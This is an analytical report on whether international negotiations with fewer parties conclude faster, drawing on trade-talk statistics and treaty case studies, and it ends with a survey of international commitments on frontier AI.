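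*A Broken Bargain*, an analysis by the British security think tank BASIC, argues that governments increasingly treat the Non-Proliferation Treaty's obligations as separate, when each was supposed to be accepted in exchange for the others. Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told the nuclear powers that they were wrong to assume other states would keep their side of the bargain regardless. Many states without nuclear weapons have already bypassed the nuclear powers. In 2017, 122 of them voted for a treaty banning the weapons completely, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

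Outsiders also object to how core groups operate. Opinio Juris' *Debating “Minilateralism”* (2009) complained that the debate over Naím's proposal all but ignored whether small-group deals would have any legal standing. Tirkey warns that powerful states can use small groups to choose a forum that favors them and escape accountability. Developing countries made similar complaints after Copenhagen.

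Naím expected outsiders to call the approach undemocratic. He replied that the deals would stay open to anyone willing to follow the rules, and that stalemate was worse. His reply is weak for a country that must accept terms it had no part in writing. The drafting of the NPT suggests a better answer, because the leading powers showed other countries the text while it could still be changed, and those countries improved it.

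Another answer is to give outsiders seats in the core. The political theorist Robyn Eckersley proposed a Climate Council of 8 to 23 members that would include vulnerable countries as well as big emitters and would answer to the full UN conference. Falkner objects that this would bring the old disagreements into the smaller group. A core probably can't be fully representative and still keep much of the advantage of being small.

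### What happens when the core splits?

A split among the leading powers does the most damage where an institution needs their consent for each new decision. Before 1990, the Security Council imposed mandatory sanctions on only two targets, Rhodesia and South Africa. After the Cold War ended, it did so more than twenty times. In February 2022, Russia vetoed a resolution against its own invasion of Ukraine. The General Assembly condemned the invasion a few days later by 141 votes to 5, but it could not compel states to act.

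Diplomats can sometimes plan for a split among the great powers. When the Security Council lifted sanctions on Iran in 2015, it arranged for them to return after a complaint unless it voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could therefore use its veto to restore sanctions rather than block them. The WTO's reverse consensus on rulings works similarly. Britain, France and Germany triggered the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned the following month. The procedure worked despite the split, but enforcement was weaker because Russia and China refused to recognise the sanctions.

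The NPT depends less on new decisions. Its 2026 review conference was the third in a row to end without an agreed outcome. Diplomats told the Arms Control Association that the American delegation insisted on a sentence saying Iran could never acquire nuclear weapons, and that Iran refused it. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, decided not to put the outcome document forward. Iran is not one of the nuclear powers, so this was partly an ordinary failure of consensus. But when the United States proposed keeping only the paragraphs on improving the review process, Russia and China opposed that.

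As Nakamitsu pointed out, the treaty's obligations remain in force. Repeated failure could still weaken members' willingness to keep them, especially now that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, has expired. But rival powers can still agree. In 1985, when their arsenals were near their Cold War peak, Washington and Moscow cooperated to bring a review conference to consensus, according to Chatham House.

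The Paris Agreement has held up best. The United States, which produces more than a tenth of the world's emissions, left in November 2020, rejoined three months later, and left again on 27 January 2026. A president can abandon such a commitment as easily as another president made it, and American-Chinese talks on AI face the same risk. But because each country sets its own target, the American withdrawal did not release other members from theirs, and no other member had left by the time it took effect. China announced in September 2025 that it would cut its emissions to 7 to 10 percent below their peak by 2035. Two months later, governments at the climate conference in Belém, Brazil, adopted a set of decisions without an American delegation, but could not agree on a plan for moving away from fossil fuels.

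## Do negotiations with fewer parties finish sooner?

In trade, where researchers have the most data, talks with fewer parties tend to finish sooner. The difference is clearest between two-country talks and larger ones. Some of the difference probably comes from harder agendas and wider disagreements in the larger talks, and would remain if fewer countries took part.

### How numbers could slow talks down

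A group of n states contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair may have a conflict to settle. Two states form one pair, ten form 45, and 100 form 4,950.

Vetoes can cause delay even if the conflicts are small. Suppose that each government has a 95 percent chance of being ready to sign in any given month, whatever the others do, and that the agreement requires every government to sign. Five governments will all be ready in 77 percent of months, and 20 governments in 36 percent. One hundred governments will all be ready in only 0.6 percent of months, so the average wait is about 14 years. If three-quarters of them were enough to conclude the agreement, 100 governments would almost never have to wait. The example exaggerates the problem, because real governments watch one another and often settle together at a deadline.

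Negotiators can also reduce the number of conflicts they have to handle. If 100 states form five blocs, only ten pairs of positions remain, though each bloc must first agree on its own position. A chair can circulate one draft for everyone to comment on, so governments don't have to exchange drafts with each other. The last government still objecting faces pressure from all the rest, which may be harder to resist in a large group than in a small one.

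Standard models of multilateral bargaining predict immediate agreement however many players there are. Miettinen and Vanberg (2023), in *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining*, get a different result by letting players commit, before each round, to rejecting any offer below a certain level, much as a government might tell its parliament that it will never accept less. The commitment holds with some fixed probability; otherwise the player finds an excuse to back down.

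In this model, having more players causes delay only when every player has a veto. If everyone must agree, players often have reason to demand too much, and the resulting delay gets worse as their number grows. If the rules let even one player be left out, the delay disappears, because anyone who demands too much risks exclusion. But the players are dividing a fixed prize, so a player left out of the deal can't undo it, whereas a large polluter outside a treaty could.

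Häge reports in *The Duration of Multilateral Negotiations in the Council of the European Union* that studies of the European Union consistently find faster decisions where a majority is enough. He explains this with a simulation in which each government looks for allies until its coalition is large enough to block a law. Of the 27 governments, 20 can pass a law and eight can block it. Under the default settings, a very patient government has about a 7 percent chance of changing its position in a round when the largest coalition has five members. The chance rises to about 97 percent once the blocking coalitions and the largest other group have 17 members between them, because the government is about to lose a vote.

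Adding governments lengthened the talks in Häge's simulation, but Toshkov found that the European Union's enlargements of 2004 and 2007 had only a limited effect on how long proposals took to pass.

### Why did each GATT round take longer?

World trade talks are the usual example of more parties causing delay. Moser and Rose (2012), in *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?*, list every round up to that year.

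| Round | Dates | Participants | Length in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva | 1947 | 23 | 6 |
| Annecy | 1949 | 13 | 4 |
| Torquay | 1950–51 | 38 | 7 |
| Geneva II | 1955–56 | 26 | 16 |
| Dillon | 1960–62 | 26 | 22 |
| Kennedy | 1964–67 | 62 | 37 |
| Tokyo | 1973–79 | 102 | 74 |
| Uruguay | 1986–94 | 123 | 91 |
| Doha | From 2001 | 153 | More than 123 by 2012 |

Moser and Rose write that trade rounds grew longer consistently with the number of participants, but the early rounds don't fit that pattern. Torquay had 38 participants and took seven months, while the next two rounds had 26 and took 16 and 22 months. The date of a round is a better guide to its length than the number of participants. After Annecy, every round took longer than the one before, even when fewer countries took part.

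Agendas grew along with membership. The first five rounds dealt almost entirely with tariffs, and the 1947 round cut 45,000 of them in six months. The Kennedy Round added rules on dumping, the Tokyo Round added codes on subsidies, technical standards and government procurement, and the Uruguay Round added services and intellectual property. Each round also left the most difficult trade barriers for the next. Even with only 26 participants, the same number as the Dillon Round, the Tokyo Round would probably have taken much longer than the Dillon Round did.

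The method of bargaining also affected how long negotiations took. In the early GATT rounds, pairs of governments exchanged offers on individual products, and many pairs could do this at the same time. Extra pairs add less time if they can work in parallel than if everyone has to settle a single text together. But *Multilateral Trade Bargaining*, a study of declassified GATT records of these offers and counteroffers, describes the negotiations as interconnected, so the pairs were not independent.

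### Eighty-eight regional agreements

Moser and Rose recognise that nine rounds are too few to generalise from, so they studied 88 regional trade agreements from 1988 to 2009. They searched news reports for the dates when governments announced that talks would begin and when they reached a deal. These dates were 28 months apart on average.

They used a Cox model, which estimates how each characteristic of a negotiation changes its chance of concluding at any moment, provided it is still under way:

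h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(−0.642 ln n − 0.687r + …)

Here h(t) is that chance after t days, h₀(t) is a baseline that can rise or fall as talks go on, and n is the number of parties. r is 1 if the parties come from more than one region and 0 otherwise. Doubling n multiplies the chance by 2 to the power of −0.642, or 0.64, so it falls by about 36 percent. If the parties come from more than one region, the chance is halved.

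For example, if talks between two neighbours had a steady 5 percent chance of concluding each month, they would take 20 months on average. With four parties the chance would be 3.2 percent and the average 31 months. If those four came from different regions, the chance would be 1.6 percent and the average about 62 months.

Talks also ended sooner among countries that were richer or more open to trade. Surprisingly, how much the parties already exported to one another made no measurable difference.

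The estimate for doubling relies on the assumption that going from two parties to four has the same effect as going from 20 to 40. Moser and Rose also compared bilateral talks with larger ones and found that bilateral talks were 2.8 times as likely to conclude at any moment. When they included both the number of parties and the bilateral distinction in the model, neither was significant at the 5 percent level. Their data therefore do not clearly show whether a group of five is faster than a group of ten, which matters more for a multilateral treaty than whether two are faster than three.

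The result for the number of parties is also less secure when the analysis accounts for whether the European Union, the United States or another trade bloc took part. The coefficient falls only slightly, to −0.504, but is no longer statistically significant. Since a bloc may send only one negotiating team, the effect of the number of parties is hard to separate from the effect of blocs.

### A second estimate for trade

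Lechner and Wüthrich (2016), in *Seal the Deal?*, studied 198 trade agreements concluded after 1990. They too found that talks with more members take longer, by about 2 percent for each additional member. This implies a very different pattern from Moser and Rose's estimate. The comparison below assumes, for the Cox model, that the baseline chance of concluding stays constant over time.

| Increase in parties | Moser and Rose | Lechner and Wüthrich |
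|---|---|---|
| From 2 to 4 | 56% longer | 4% longer |
| From 2 to 10 | 2.8 times as long | 19% longer |
| From 10 to 50 | 2.8 times as long | 2.4 times as long |

The two estimates are similar for a group that expands from ten parties to 50, but very different for small groups. This is partly because the first few additions matter most in a formula based on doublings and least in one that uses a fixed percentage per member. Lechner and Wüthrich also controlled for more features of each agreement, including its ambition and enforcement. If large groups tend to negotiate different kinds of agreement, those controls could account for some of the effect that Moser and Rose attribute to the number of parties.

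Bilateral talks vary greatly in length. In Lechner and Wüthrich's data, talks between India and Sri Lanka took 26 days, while those between Australia and Korea took almost 14 years.

Outside trade, the evidence is thinner. Gilligan noted in 2004 how little data there was. Gilligan and Simonelli (2006), in *International Multilateral Agreement Negotiations*, then recorded the length of talks and the number of negotiating states for 170 agreements on a range of subjects. Simonelli (2011), in *Bargaining over International Multilateral Agreements*, tested several possible influences on 168 negotiations, including the number of parties. The abstract gives no result for the number of parties. It does report that when an international organisation made the first proposal, talks on security agreements took longer and talks on other subjects took less time.

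### Deeper agreements take longer

A small group may finish quickly because it is attempting less. *Choosing not to conclude* (Konken, 2021) reports that the shortest American trade negotiation since 1980 took three months and produced a shallow agreement with China in 2020.

Mölders (2016), in *On the Path to Trade Liberalisation*, included both the number of parties and the depth of the agreement in one analysis to separate their effects. Bilateral talks were significantly faster than larger ones. Agreements with more provisions that went beyond WTO rules or covered subjects outside them took longer to negotiate and to ratify. Counting these provisions measures only de jure depth. Mölders also notes evidence that countries ratify faster after longer negotiations, perhaps because negotiators have already dealt with objections that would otherwise come up in parliament. Some of the time saved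 by a quick negotiation may therefore be lost during ratification.

Lechner and Wüthrich measured each agreement's ambition by comparing it with what its members had accepted before, using 152 yes-or-no features such as whether it opened up education services. Democracies usually finished negotiations sooner than other countries. This advantage disappeared once an agreement required them to go beyond their earlier commitments on about 19 percent of the features. Roughly a third of the agreements did so. Services, investment, intellectual property and standards caused democratic governments the most trouble.

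Lechner and Wüthrich used the same features to measure each country's bargaining position, assuming that governments start from the most they have accepted in the past. Countries with similar records were more likely to begin talks. Once talks had begun, how far apart the positions were had no clear link to how long the talks took. Lechner and Wüthrich did find a link in a later version of the analysis, so the earlier result should not count for much. If countries with very different positions seldom start talks, estimates based on observed negotiations will also understate how much disagreement slows bargaining.

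### Why permanent deals invite harder bargaining

Downs and colleagues' tariff model implies that deep cuts need a long future in which countries can punish cheating. Fearon (1998) points out in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* that a long future also gives countries more reason to bargain hard over the terms.

His model has two phases. States first bargain over which of several possible agreements to adopt. They all prefer any of these agreements to none, but they disagree about which is best, and each can hold out, hoping another will give in. Once they settle on one, they enter a repeated prisoners' dilemma. If states care a lot about the future, cooperation in the second phase is easier to sustain, but agreement in the first is harder to reach because they put more value on the future benefits of favourable terms.

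Suppose an agreement would bring each of two governments $100 million a year, but they disagree about a clause worth $10 million a year to whichever gets its way. If the agreement will last five years, winning is worth $50 million (ignoring interest), so a government might hold out for up to six months. If it will last 20 years, winning is worth $200 million, and a government might hold out for up to two years. Neither government knows exactly how long the other will wait, so both may try to look more patient than they are.

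A fixed term should therefore speed up talks. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff, 2015) tested this on a random sample of agreements from different fields. Agreements without a fixed term took twice as long to negotiate as those that had one or were short-term for some other reason.

This is good support for Fearon's prediction but weaker evidence that adding an expiry date would halve the length of a given negotiation, because governments may choose fixed terms for routine matters that they could have settled quickly anyway. Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff acknowledge that an expiry date also has a drawback, which is that the agreement may not last. Members have to bargain again if they want to renew it, and those that expect it to lapse have less reason to fear punishment near the end.

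Escape clauses seem to work similarly. In the trade agreements that Lechner and Wüthrich studied, talks were about 11 percent shorter for each extra point on a five-point scale of permitted exceptions, such as emergency duties on imports. Talks were longer when the conditions on using those exceptions were stricter. The strength of the agreement's dispute procedure made no clear difference. Negotiators can apparently save time by making a commitment easier to suspend, but this may also make it shallower.

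### The talks that never finished

Moser and Rose studied 88 negotiations and Lechner and Wüthrich studied 198, all of which ended in agreement, so their data exclude negotiations that dragged on and collapsed. If large groups fail more often than small ones, these studies will understate how much having more parties hinders negotiations, because they include only the large groups that managed to agree.

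Konken collected the missing cases for two countries. The data cover 68 attempts by the United States and Canada to negotiate trade agreements between 1980 and 2020, excluding talks in the GATT or WTO. Of these attempts, 46 percent failed, meaning that the parties had not met for 18 months and had no plans to meet in the next 12.

| Outcome | Attempts | Average number of parties | Average length in months |
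|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 31 | 9.7 | 36.6 |
| Succeeded or still under way | 37 | 3.4 | 21.8 |

A few very large negotiations raise the average number of parties among the failures. Konken writes that almost all failures involved more than two countries, but the paper's tables imply that 17 of the 31 were bilateral. The tables also imply that 37 percent of bilateral attempts failed, compared with 64 percent of larger ones. This gap is substantial but imprecise, because there were only 22 larger attempts. In a regression that accounted for other differences, such as whether the partner was a developing country, the effect of having more than two parties was not statistically significant.

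Failure also became more likely as each country signed more agreements. In Konken's model, the predicted chance of failure rises from 34 percent for a country with one earlier agreement to 74 percent for a country with 15. Governments may have made the easy deals first, and they lose less by walking away when many markets are already open. The same changes could have lengthened the later GATT rounds, regardless of how many countries took part.

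Another kind of selection makes small groups look faster than they are. Governments tend to form small groups with countries that already want roughly the same thing. Five like-minded states might finish in a year because they agree, and adding five more like-minded states might delay them very little. Five states picked because they are the main rivals in some field could take longer than 50 with no serious quarrel. Lechner and Wüthrich tried to correct for which countries begin talks, but such a correction can use only measured characteristics, and a government's eagerness for a deal is hard to measure.

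Canada's experience in Central America shows how hard it is to separate the effect of having fewer parties from the effect of having more willing ones. Canada negotiated with Honduras, Guatemala, Nicaragua and El Salvador together for 113 months without reaching an agreement, then signed one with Honduras alone. It might have finished years earlier by starting with one country, but Honduras was presumably the most willing of the four, and a bilateral negotiation with one of the others might also have failed.

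## What made some treaty processes fast and others slow?

Outside trade, the number of parties is a poor guide to how long talks take. The United States and the Soviet Union took nine years to negotiate START I, which cut their long-range nuclear weapons, while about 60 governments agreed in two months to warn each other of nuclear accidents.

The table ranks ten negotiations by speed, measured from the start of formal talks to adoption of the text, or to signature for treaties between two or three states. The landmine negotiation is measured from Canada's public call for a treaty. The main holders are the states with most of the weapons, production or other capacity that the treaty regulates.

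| Treaty | Negotiating states | Decision rule | Start to adoption | Adoption to entry into force | Did the main holders join? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban, 1963 | 3 | All must agree | 3 weeks | 2 months | Not France or China |
| Nuclear accident notification, 1986 | About 60 | Consensus | 2 months | 1 month | Yes, within a few years |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | About 60 | Consensus in practice | 10 months | 16 months | Yes |
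| Ottawa landmine ban, 1997 | About 90 | Two-thirds vote if consensus failed | 11 months | 17 months | Not the US, Russia or China |
| Comprehensive test ban, 1996 | 38, later 61 | Consensus, then a General Assembly vote | 32 months | Not in force | The US and China only signed |
| Pandemic Agreement, 2025 | WHO's members | Consensus in practice | 39 months | Not yet open for signature | Nobody can join yet |
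| High seas treaty, 2023 | Open to all UN members | Two-thirds vote if consensus failed | 58 months | 31 months | Not the US or Russia |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | 2 | Both must agree | 72 months | 6 months | Yes, until the US left in 2019 |
| Law of the Sea, 1982 | About 160 | Two-thirds vote if consensus failed | 101 months | 151 months | Not the US |
| START I, 1991 | 2 | Both must agree | 109 months | 40 months | Yes |

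Two of the three smallest groups are among the three slowest. The ten treaties were picked for their variety, so they can't show what is typical, but they include some useful comparisons between similar cases.

### The test ban: eight years and ten days

The Partial Test Ban Treaty forbids nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Talks on ending nuclear tests began in May 1955 in a five-country UN subcommittee, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space*. At first the Western powers would accept a ban only alongside other disarmament measures. The United States and Britain dropped that condition in 1959, and the Soviet Union briefly imposed a similar one in 1961.

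Inspections were a more persistent problem. Instruments abroad could detect large explosions in the air but could not reliably tell small underground explosions from earthquakes. In 1958, experts from eight countries proposed 170 to 180 control posts on land and ten on ships, with inspections of suspicious sites. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union then met in Geneva almost continuously from October 1958 to January 1962 without agreeing on a treaty. New American data made agreement harder by showing that the proposed methods worked less well than the experts had thought. The Soviet Union would allow at most three inspections a year, while the United States eventually reduced its demand to seven.

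The talks then moved to the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee, which had 17 active members because France never took its seat, according to the IAEA. This larger group also could not agree on inspections.

On 2 July 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, said he would accept a ban that left out underground tests and so needed no inspections. His government had rejected the same idea a year earlier. When the American envoy Averell Harriman and the British minister Lord Hailsham met him in Moscow on 15 July, he withdrew his offer of two or three inspections, according to the Office of the Historian's *338. Editorial Note*, and the envoys agreed to work on the narrower ban. He also stopped insisting that France be an original signatory. The negotiators initialled a text on 25 July, and ministers signed it on 5 August.

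The three governments agreed quickly in Moscow once they gave up on the part of the problem that required inspections. The small number of parties can't explain the speed, because the same three had failed to agree in 39 months in Geneva.

Khrushchev's reasons for changing his mind are less clear. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had shown both sides how close they could come to war. Harriman thought Khrushchev was mainly interested in his quarrel with China, which would be isolated if it refused to join a popular treaty. If Harriman was right, China's refusal made the treaty more attractive to Khrushchev.

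The narrower ban reduced fallout but let the superpowers keep developing weapons through underground tests. The historian Richard Rhodes, whom the Nuclear Museum quotes, says the ban did little to limit their arms race, although it slowed the spread of nuclear weapons by making tests more expensive.

The three founders also kept a veto over amendments, as the treaty text in the National Archives' *Test Ban Treaty (1963)* shows. In 1991, members held a conference on extending the ban to underground tests, and the United States made clear that it would block this change.

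### How Ottawa chose its negotiators

The Ottawa treaty bans anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on or comes near them. It followed an attempt to tighten the mine rules of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where any state could block a ban. That attempt ended in May 1996 with new restrictions but no ban.

Canada invited governments that favoured a ban to a meeting in Ottawa that October. At the end of the meeting, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised them by asking them to return before the end of 1997 to sign a treaty. Only about 50 governments publicly supported a complete ban at the time, according to *An international ban on anti-personnel mines* (Maslen and Herby, 1998), an account by two members of the Red Cross delegation to the final talks.

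Austria already had a draft, which it circulated in November and revised after a meeting of 111 governments in Vienna. *Convention on the Prohibition of the Use, Stockpiling, Production and Transfer* (Casey-Maslen, 2010) describes how a core group, which initially included Austria, Canada, Norway, Mexico and South Africa, kept the process moving. In June 1997, 156 states attended a conference in Brussels, and 97 of them signed a declaration supporting a comprehensive ban.

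Only states that supported the declaration could vote at the final conference in Oslo, which opened on 1 September. Everyone else could attend as an observer. The rules also allowed a two-thirds vote if consensus failed. The organisers could therefore admit almost any government without letting opponents of a ban block it.

The United States was a full participant at Oslo. It asked for two exceptions, one for Korea, where it relied on mines, and one for anti-personnel mines in mixed weapons systems. Negotiators also discussed letting any state postpone its obligations for a period, but the United States did not think the proposed version would let it join early. The other governments rejected the exceptions and dropped the postponement. African states, about a third of the participants, held out for an immediate ban, according to the Acronym Institute.

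Oslo is one of the few cases in which an identifiable state's absence let others promise more. Other members could also have used a general postponement granted to win over the United States. By Gilligan's argument, an exception for Korea alone need not have weakened anyone else's obligations. But governments had also rejected another state's request to use mines in "exceptional circumstances", and granting one exception would have made such requests harder to refuse.

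The supporters of a ban relaxed some of its terms. Austria's first draft gave members one year to destroy their stockpiles and five to clear their minefields, with short extensions. The final treaty allows four years for stockpiles and ten for minefields, and severely affected states can ask for up to ten more years at a time. Some governments wanted detailed verification, but the treaty relies mainly on annual reports and allows fact-finding missions when members doubt another's compliance. The negotiators therefore did not have to design an inspection system like the one that had delayed the test ban.

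They adopted the text on 18 September 1997, and 122 states signed it that December, 14 months after Axworthy's challenge. The treaty demanded a lot from members that had relied on mines. By 2026, 94 countries had finished destroying their stockpiles, more than 55 million mines in total, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). Some of those governments might have destroyed old mines anyway, but a treaty agreed quickly can clearly still impose substantial obligations.

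### Five countries leave

Russia never joined the landmine ban treaty and has used anti-personnel mines extensively in Ukraine. In March 2025, the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the treaty because of the growing military threat from Russia and Belarus (Liang 2025, *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty*). Finland's prime minister backed withdrawal in April.

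The three Baltic states' withdrawals from the Mine Ban Treaty took effect in December 2025, Finland's in January 2026 and Poland's on 20 February 2026. Global Rift counted 162 remaining members in December 2026. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that Finland, Lithuania and Poland also planned to produce new mines.

The five joined between 2003 and 2012, when war with Russia seemed unlikely. Their departure shows the risk of leaving out a main holder of a weapon, since the members with most to fear from that country may later decide that keeping their promise is too dangerous. But Norway also borders Russia and has stayed, so a dangerous neighbour outside the treaty does not make withdrawal inevitable.

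The withdrawal clause may have encouraged the five to act early. A member can normally leave after six months' notice, but if it is at war when the notice expires, it remains bound until the war ends. The negotiators wanted to keep the ban in force during wars, but the clause also gives a government that expects a war a reason to leave before one begins. Ukraine, already at war, tried to suspend the treaty in July 2025 rather than withdraw. The other members replied that the treaty does not allow suspension.

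### When does the clock start and stop?

The Moscow talks lasted 12 days according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* and ten according to the State Department. ADST (2016), an oral history archive, counts 21 days to signature. The choice of starting date changes the length of the process much more than the differences between these counts.

| Treaty | Later starting point | Time to adoption | Earlier starting point | Time to adoption |
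|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ottawa landmine ban | Oslo conference, September 1997 | 17 days | French request to review the old mine rules, 1993 | About 4 years |
| Partial Test Ban | Moscow talks, July 1963 | 3 weeks | UN subcommittee, May 1955 | 8 years 3 months |
| INF Treaty | Soviet offer of a separate deal, February 1987 | 9 months | First talks, November 1981 | 6 years |
| Montreal Protocol | Protocol talks, December 1986 | 10 months | Talks on its parent convention, January 1982 | 5 years 8 months |
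| High seas treaty | Conference, September 2018 | 4 years 10 months | UN working group, February 2006 | 17 years 4 months |

The test ban took longer than the INF Treaty and almost as long as START I if we count from 1955. The landmine ban was the fastest of them all if we count from the opening in Oslo. Counting from the later start dates gives a fair estimate of how fast governments can settle a text once they have explored the problem and most of them want a deal. Governments starting on a new subject should expect to take closer to the time counted from the earlier dates.

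Entry into force is a misleading measure of speed because negotiators choose the threshold. The accident convention needed three states to accept it, so it was in force within about a month. The Ottawa treaty needed 40. Some governments in Oslo thought that was too many, and the Red Cross pointed out that the 1949 Geneva Conventions had needed only two. Others wanted more than 40 because giving up mines affected their security. The Montreal Protocol needed 11 ratifications, but they had to come from states with at least two-thirds of world consumption of the controlled chemicals. That kind of threshold takes longer to reach, but outsiders learn much more when it is met.

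The ranking changes again if speed is measured by how long it took to cover the states that matter. France tested nuclear weapons in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980, so the nuclear powers of the time had not all stopped until 25 years after the first talks. The INF Treaty bound both main holders of the missiles it banned as soon as it took effect, less than seven years after its first talks, and they destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles in the next three years. The Law of the Sea Convention gained most of the rich countries only after a 1994 agreement rewrote its rules on seabed mining, and the United States still hasn't joined. The Ottawa treaty has never covered the biggest military powers and has lost members since 2025.

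### Two disasters

A recent shock may explain why some treaties are made quickly. On 26 April 1986, a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine. The Soviet government said nothing publicly until Swedish technicians detected the fallout two days later. The IAEA's board called for a convention in May, experts drafted it between 21 July and 15 August, and governments adopted it on 26 September.

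Governments negotiated the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident quickly, partly because the IAEA had already published voluntary guidelines on reporting such accidents in 1985. The convention also required little of them. A state must promptly notify others of an accident that could spread significant radiation across its borders, and provide details such as its time, location and likely cause. The convention sets no safety standards and does not settle who pays for the damage. Reporting accidents involving nuclear weapons is voluntary. Almost every government stood to gain from early warnings, and giving them risked little more than embarrassment.

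Covid-19 was a far larger shock, but the negotiations that followed were slow. Members of the World Health Organization (WHO) began talks on a Pandemic Agreement in February 2022, missed their deadline of May 2024, and adopted the agreement on 20 May 2025, according to WHO. The United States had left the talks in January 2025.

The most contested part, an annex that would set up a system for sharing dangerous pathogens, their genetic data and the resulting benefits, remains unfinished. Countries that share samples want a guaranteed share of the vaccines and drugs that companies develop from them. Under the agreement, participating manufacturers would aim to make 20 percent of their production available to WHO in a pandemic, with at least half of that donated. The annex has to turn this into rules for laboratories, databases and companies, so it divides countries that mainly supply samples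 from those that make the products.

Negotiators got the main agreement adopted by postponing this dispute, but countries can't sign the agreement until they have also adopted the annex. They missed a deadline in May 2026, and talks in September ended without consensus. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that several delegations said there was no reason to rush. In November members recommitted to finishing by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). Even if they succeed, the text will have taken more than five years to complete, and 60 countries must then ratify it.

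Chernobyl and Covid-19 both created pressure for a treaty. After Chernobyl, governments chose a limited obligation that suited nearly all of them. After Covid-19, they took on a dispute over who gets scarce medicines, and the pressure faded before they settled it. A disaster seems to speed up an agreement only if governments can finish negotiating before the pressure fades.

### What else sped up the talks?

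Narrow scope is the best-supported explanation for why some treaty processes were fast. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated INF and START I over much of the same decade, with many of the same officials, but START I took more than three years longer. INF abolished a whole class of missiles, so after the deadline any such missile would be a violation. START I let each side keep thousands of warheads, so the two countries had to agree on how to count those on bombers, submarines and land-based missiles.

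The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) talks made little progress while Moscow insisted on a wider package that included limits on American missile defences. Mikhail Gorbachev separated INF from that package in February 1987, and the two sides signed a treaty in December. The Law of the Sea conference kept navigation, fishing, seabed mining and much else in one package, so any major dispute could hold up the whole text. A narrower agenda is also partly a result of states' willingness to agree, as Khrushchev's change of mind about a limited test ban suggests.

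Earlier technical work probably speeds up treaty negotiations, but slow ones had it too. The high seas negotiators drew on more than a decade of preparatory meetings. In the test ban talks, better seismic data initially widened the disagreement between the sides.

Whether the rules allowed a vote explains less of the difference in speed than Ottawa's success suggests. The accident convention passed quickly by consensus, while the Law of the Sea and high seas talks were slow even though their rules allowed a vote. Chairs hesitate to call a vote that would drive away states whose participation matters. The Ottawa organisers could credibly threaten a vote because they were prepared to go ahead without the United States.

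The absence of holdouts explains the speed of the Ottawa process better than the voting rule alone. The founders of the test ban similarly went ahead without France and China. The Montreal Protocol is the clearest case of a treaty that was negotiated quickly and still bound the main producers and consumers, but the talks built on an existing convention, and the protocol gave outsiders strong reasons to join. Governments can save time by leaving out holdouts, but the value of the resulting treaty depends on how much of its effect those states can undo.

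Leaders' attention can break a deadlock when a few people have the power to make the necessary concession. Khrushchev could abandon his position on underground tests in a speech, and Gorbachev could separate INF from missile defence. The pandemic talks had high-level support from the start, since more than 20 national leaders had called for a treaty in March 2021. In June 2026, WHO published an open letter appealing to the leaders of the G7, the G20, BRICS and all other nations to help finish the annex. But the remaining disputes involve laboratories, databases and drug companies in many countries, so one or two leaders can't settle them by changing their minds.

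## How broad and how deep are the international commitments on frontier AI so far?

Governments have agreed on many international texts about AI since 2023, but no agreement between states limits how companies train or release the most capable models. The texts range from declarations with more than 80 signatories to an understanding between two presidents. Almost all are shallow, including those with very few parties.

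Coverage is fairly easy to judge, because most frontier developers (the companies that build the most capable models) are American or Chinese. An agreement that lacks either country misses a large part of frontier development, however many others join. Depth depends on how much an agreement requires beyond what governments and companies were already doing.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in England. The United States and China signed, so the declaration covered nearly all frontier developers. The signatories acknowledged that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm, and agreed to study the risks together and develop their own policies, but they did not promise to restrict anything. The summit also led to a regular international report on AI safety.

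China attended the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, but did not sign the ministerial statement. The 27 countries and the European Union that did sign went a little further than they had at Bletchley. They planned to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards, for example if it could help people make chemical or biological weapons. This is weak evidence of a tradeoff between breadth and depth, because six more months of work could also explain the more specific wording. The plan also had little effect, since governments did not agree on any such thresholds at the following summit.

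Companies made the deepest promises in Seoul. Sixteen developers, later 20, promised to publish rules for handling severe risks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they would set themselves. Most were American, but China's Zhipu was among the first sixteen. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published such rules before the summit, so they had little new to do. The promise probably influenced other companies. By the end of 2025, METR, which evaluates AI systems, had counted twelve companies with published policies, including Meta, Microsoft and Amazon but no Chinese companies.

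About 60 countries, including China and India, signed a statement on AI in Paris in February 2025. The United States and Britain refused. Even without the United States, the statement had less about severe risks than the Bletchley Declaration. This suggests that American reluctance had not been the main obstacle to deeper commitments.

More than 80 countries endorsed the declaration of the New Delhi summit in February 2026, this time including both the United States and China. It listed voluntary initiatives, many of them about spreading the benefits of AI. The summits had therefore become much broader without becoming deeper. But their purpose had also changed. Britain had named its summit for AI safety, France for action and India for impact. The growing number of countries may have contributed to this, but judging by the Paris statement, it was not the only cause.

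### The one binding treaty

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member countries, opened the first binding treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain, Canada, Japan and the European Union have signed it, but China has not. The treaty needed five ratifications to enter into force and did not have them by the end of 2025.

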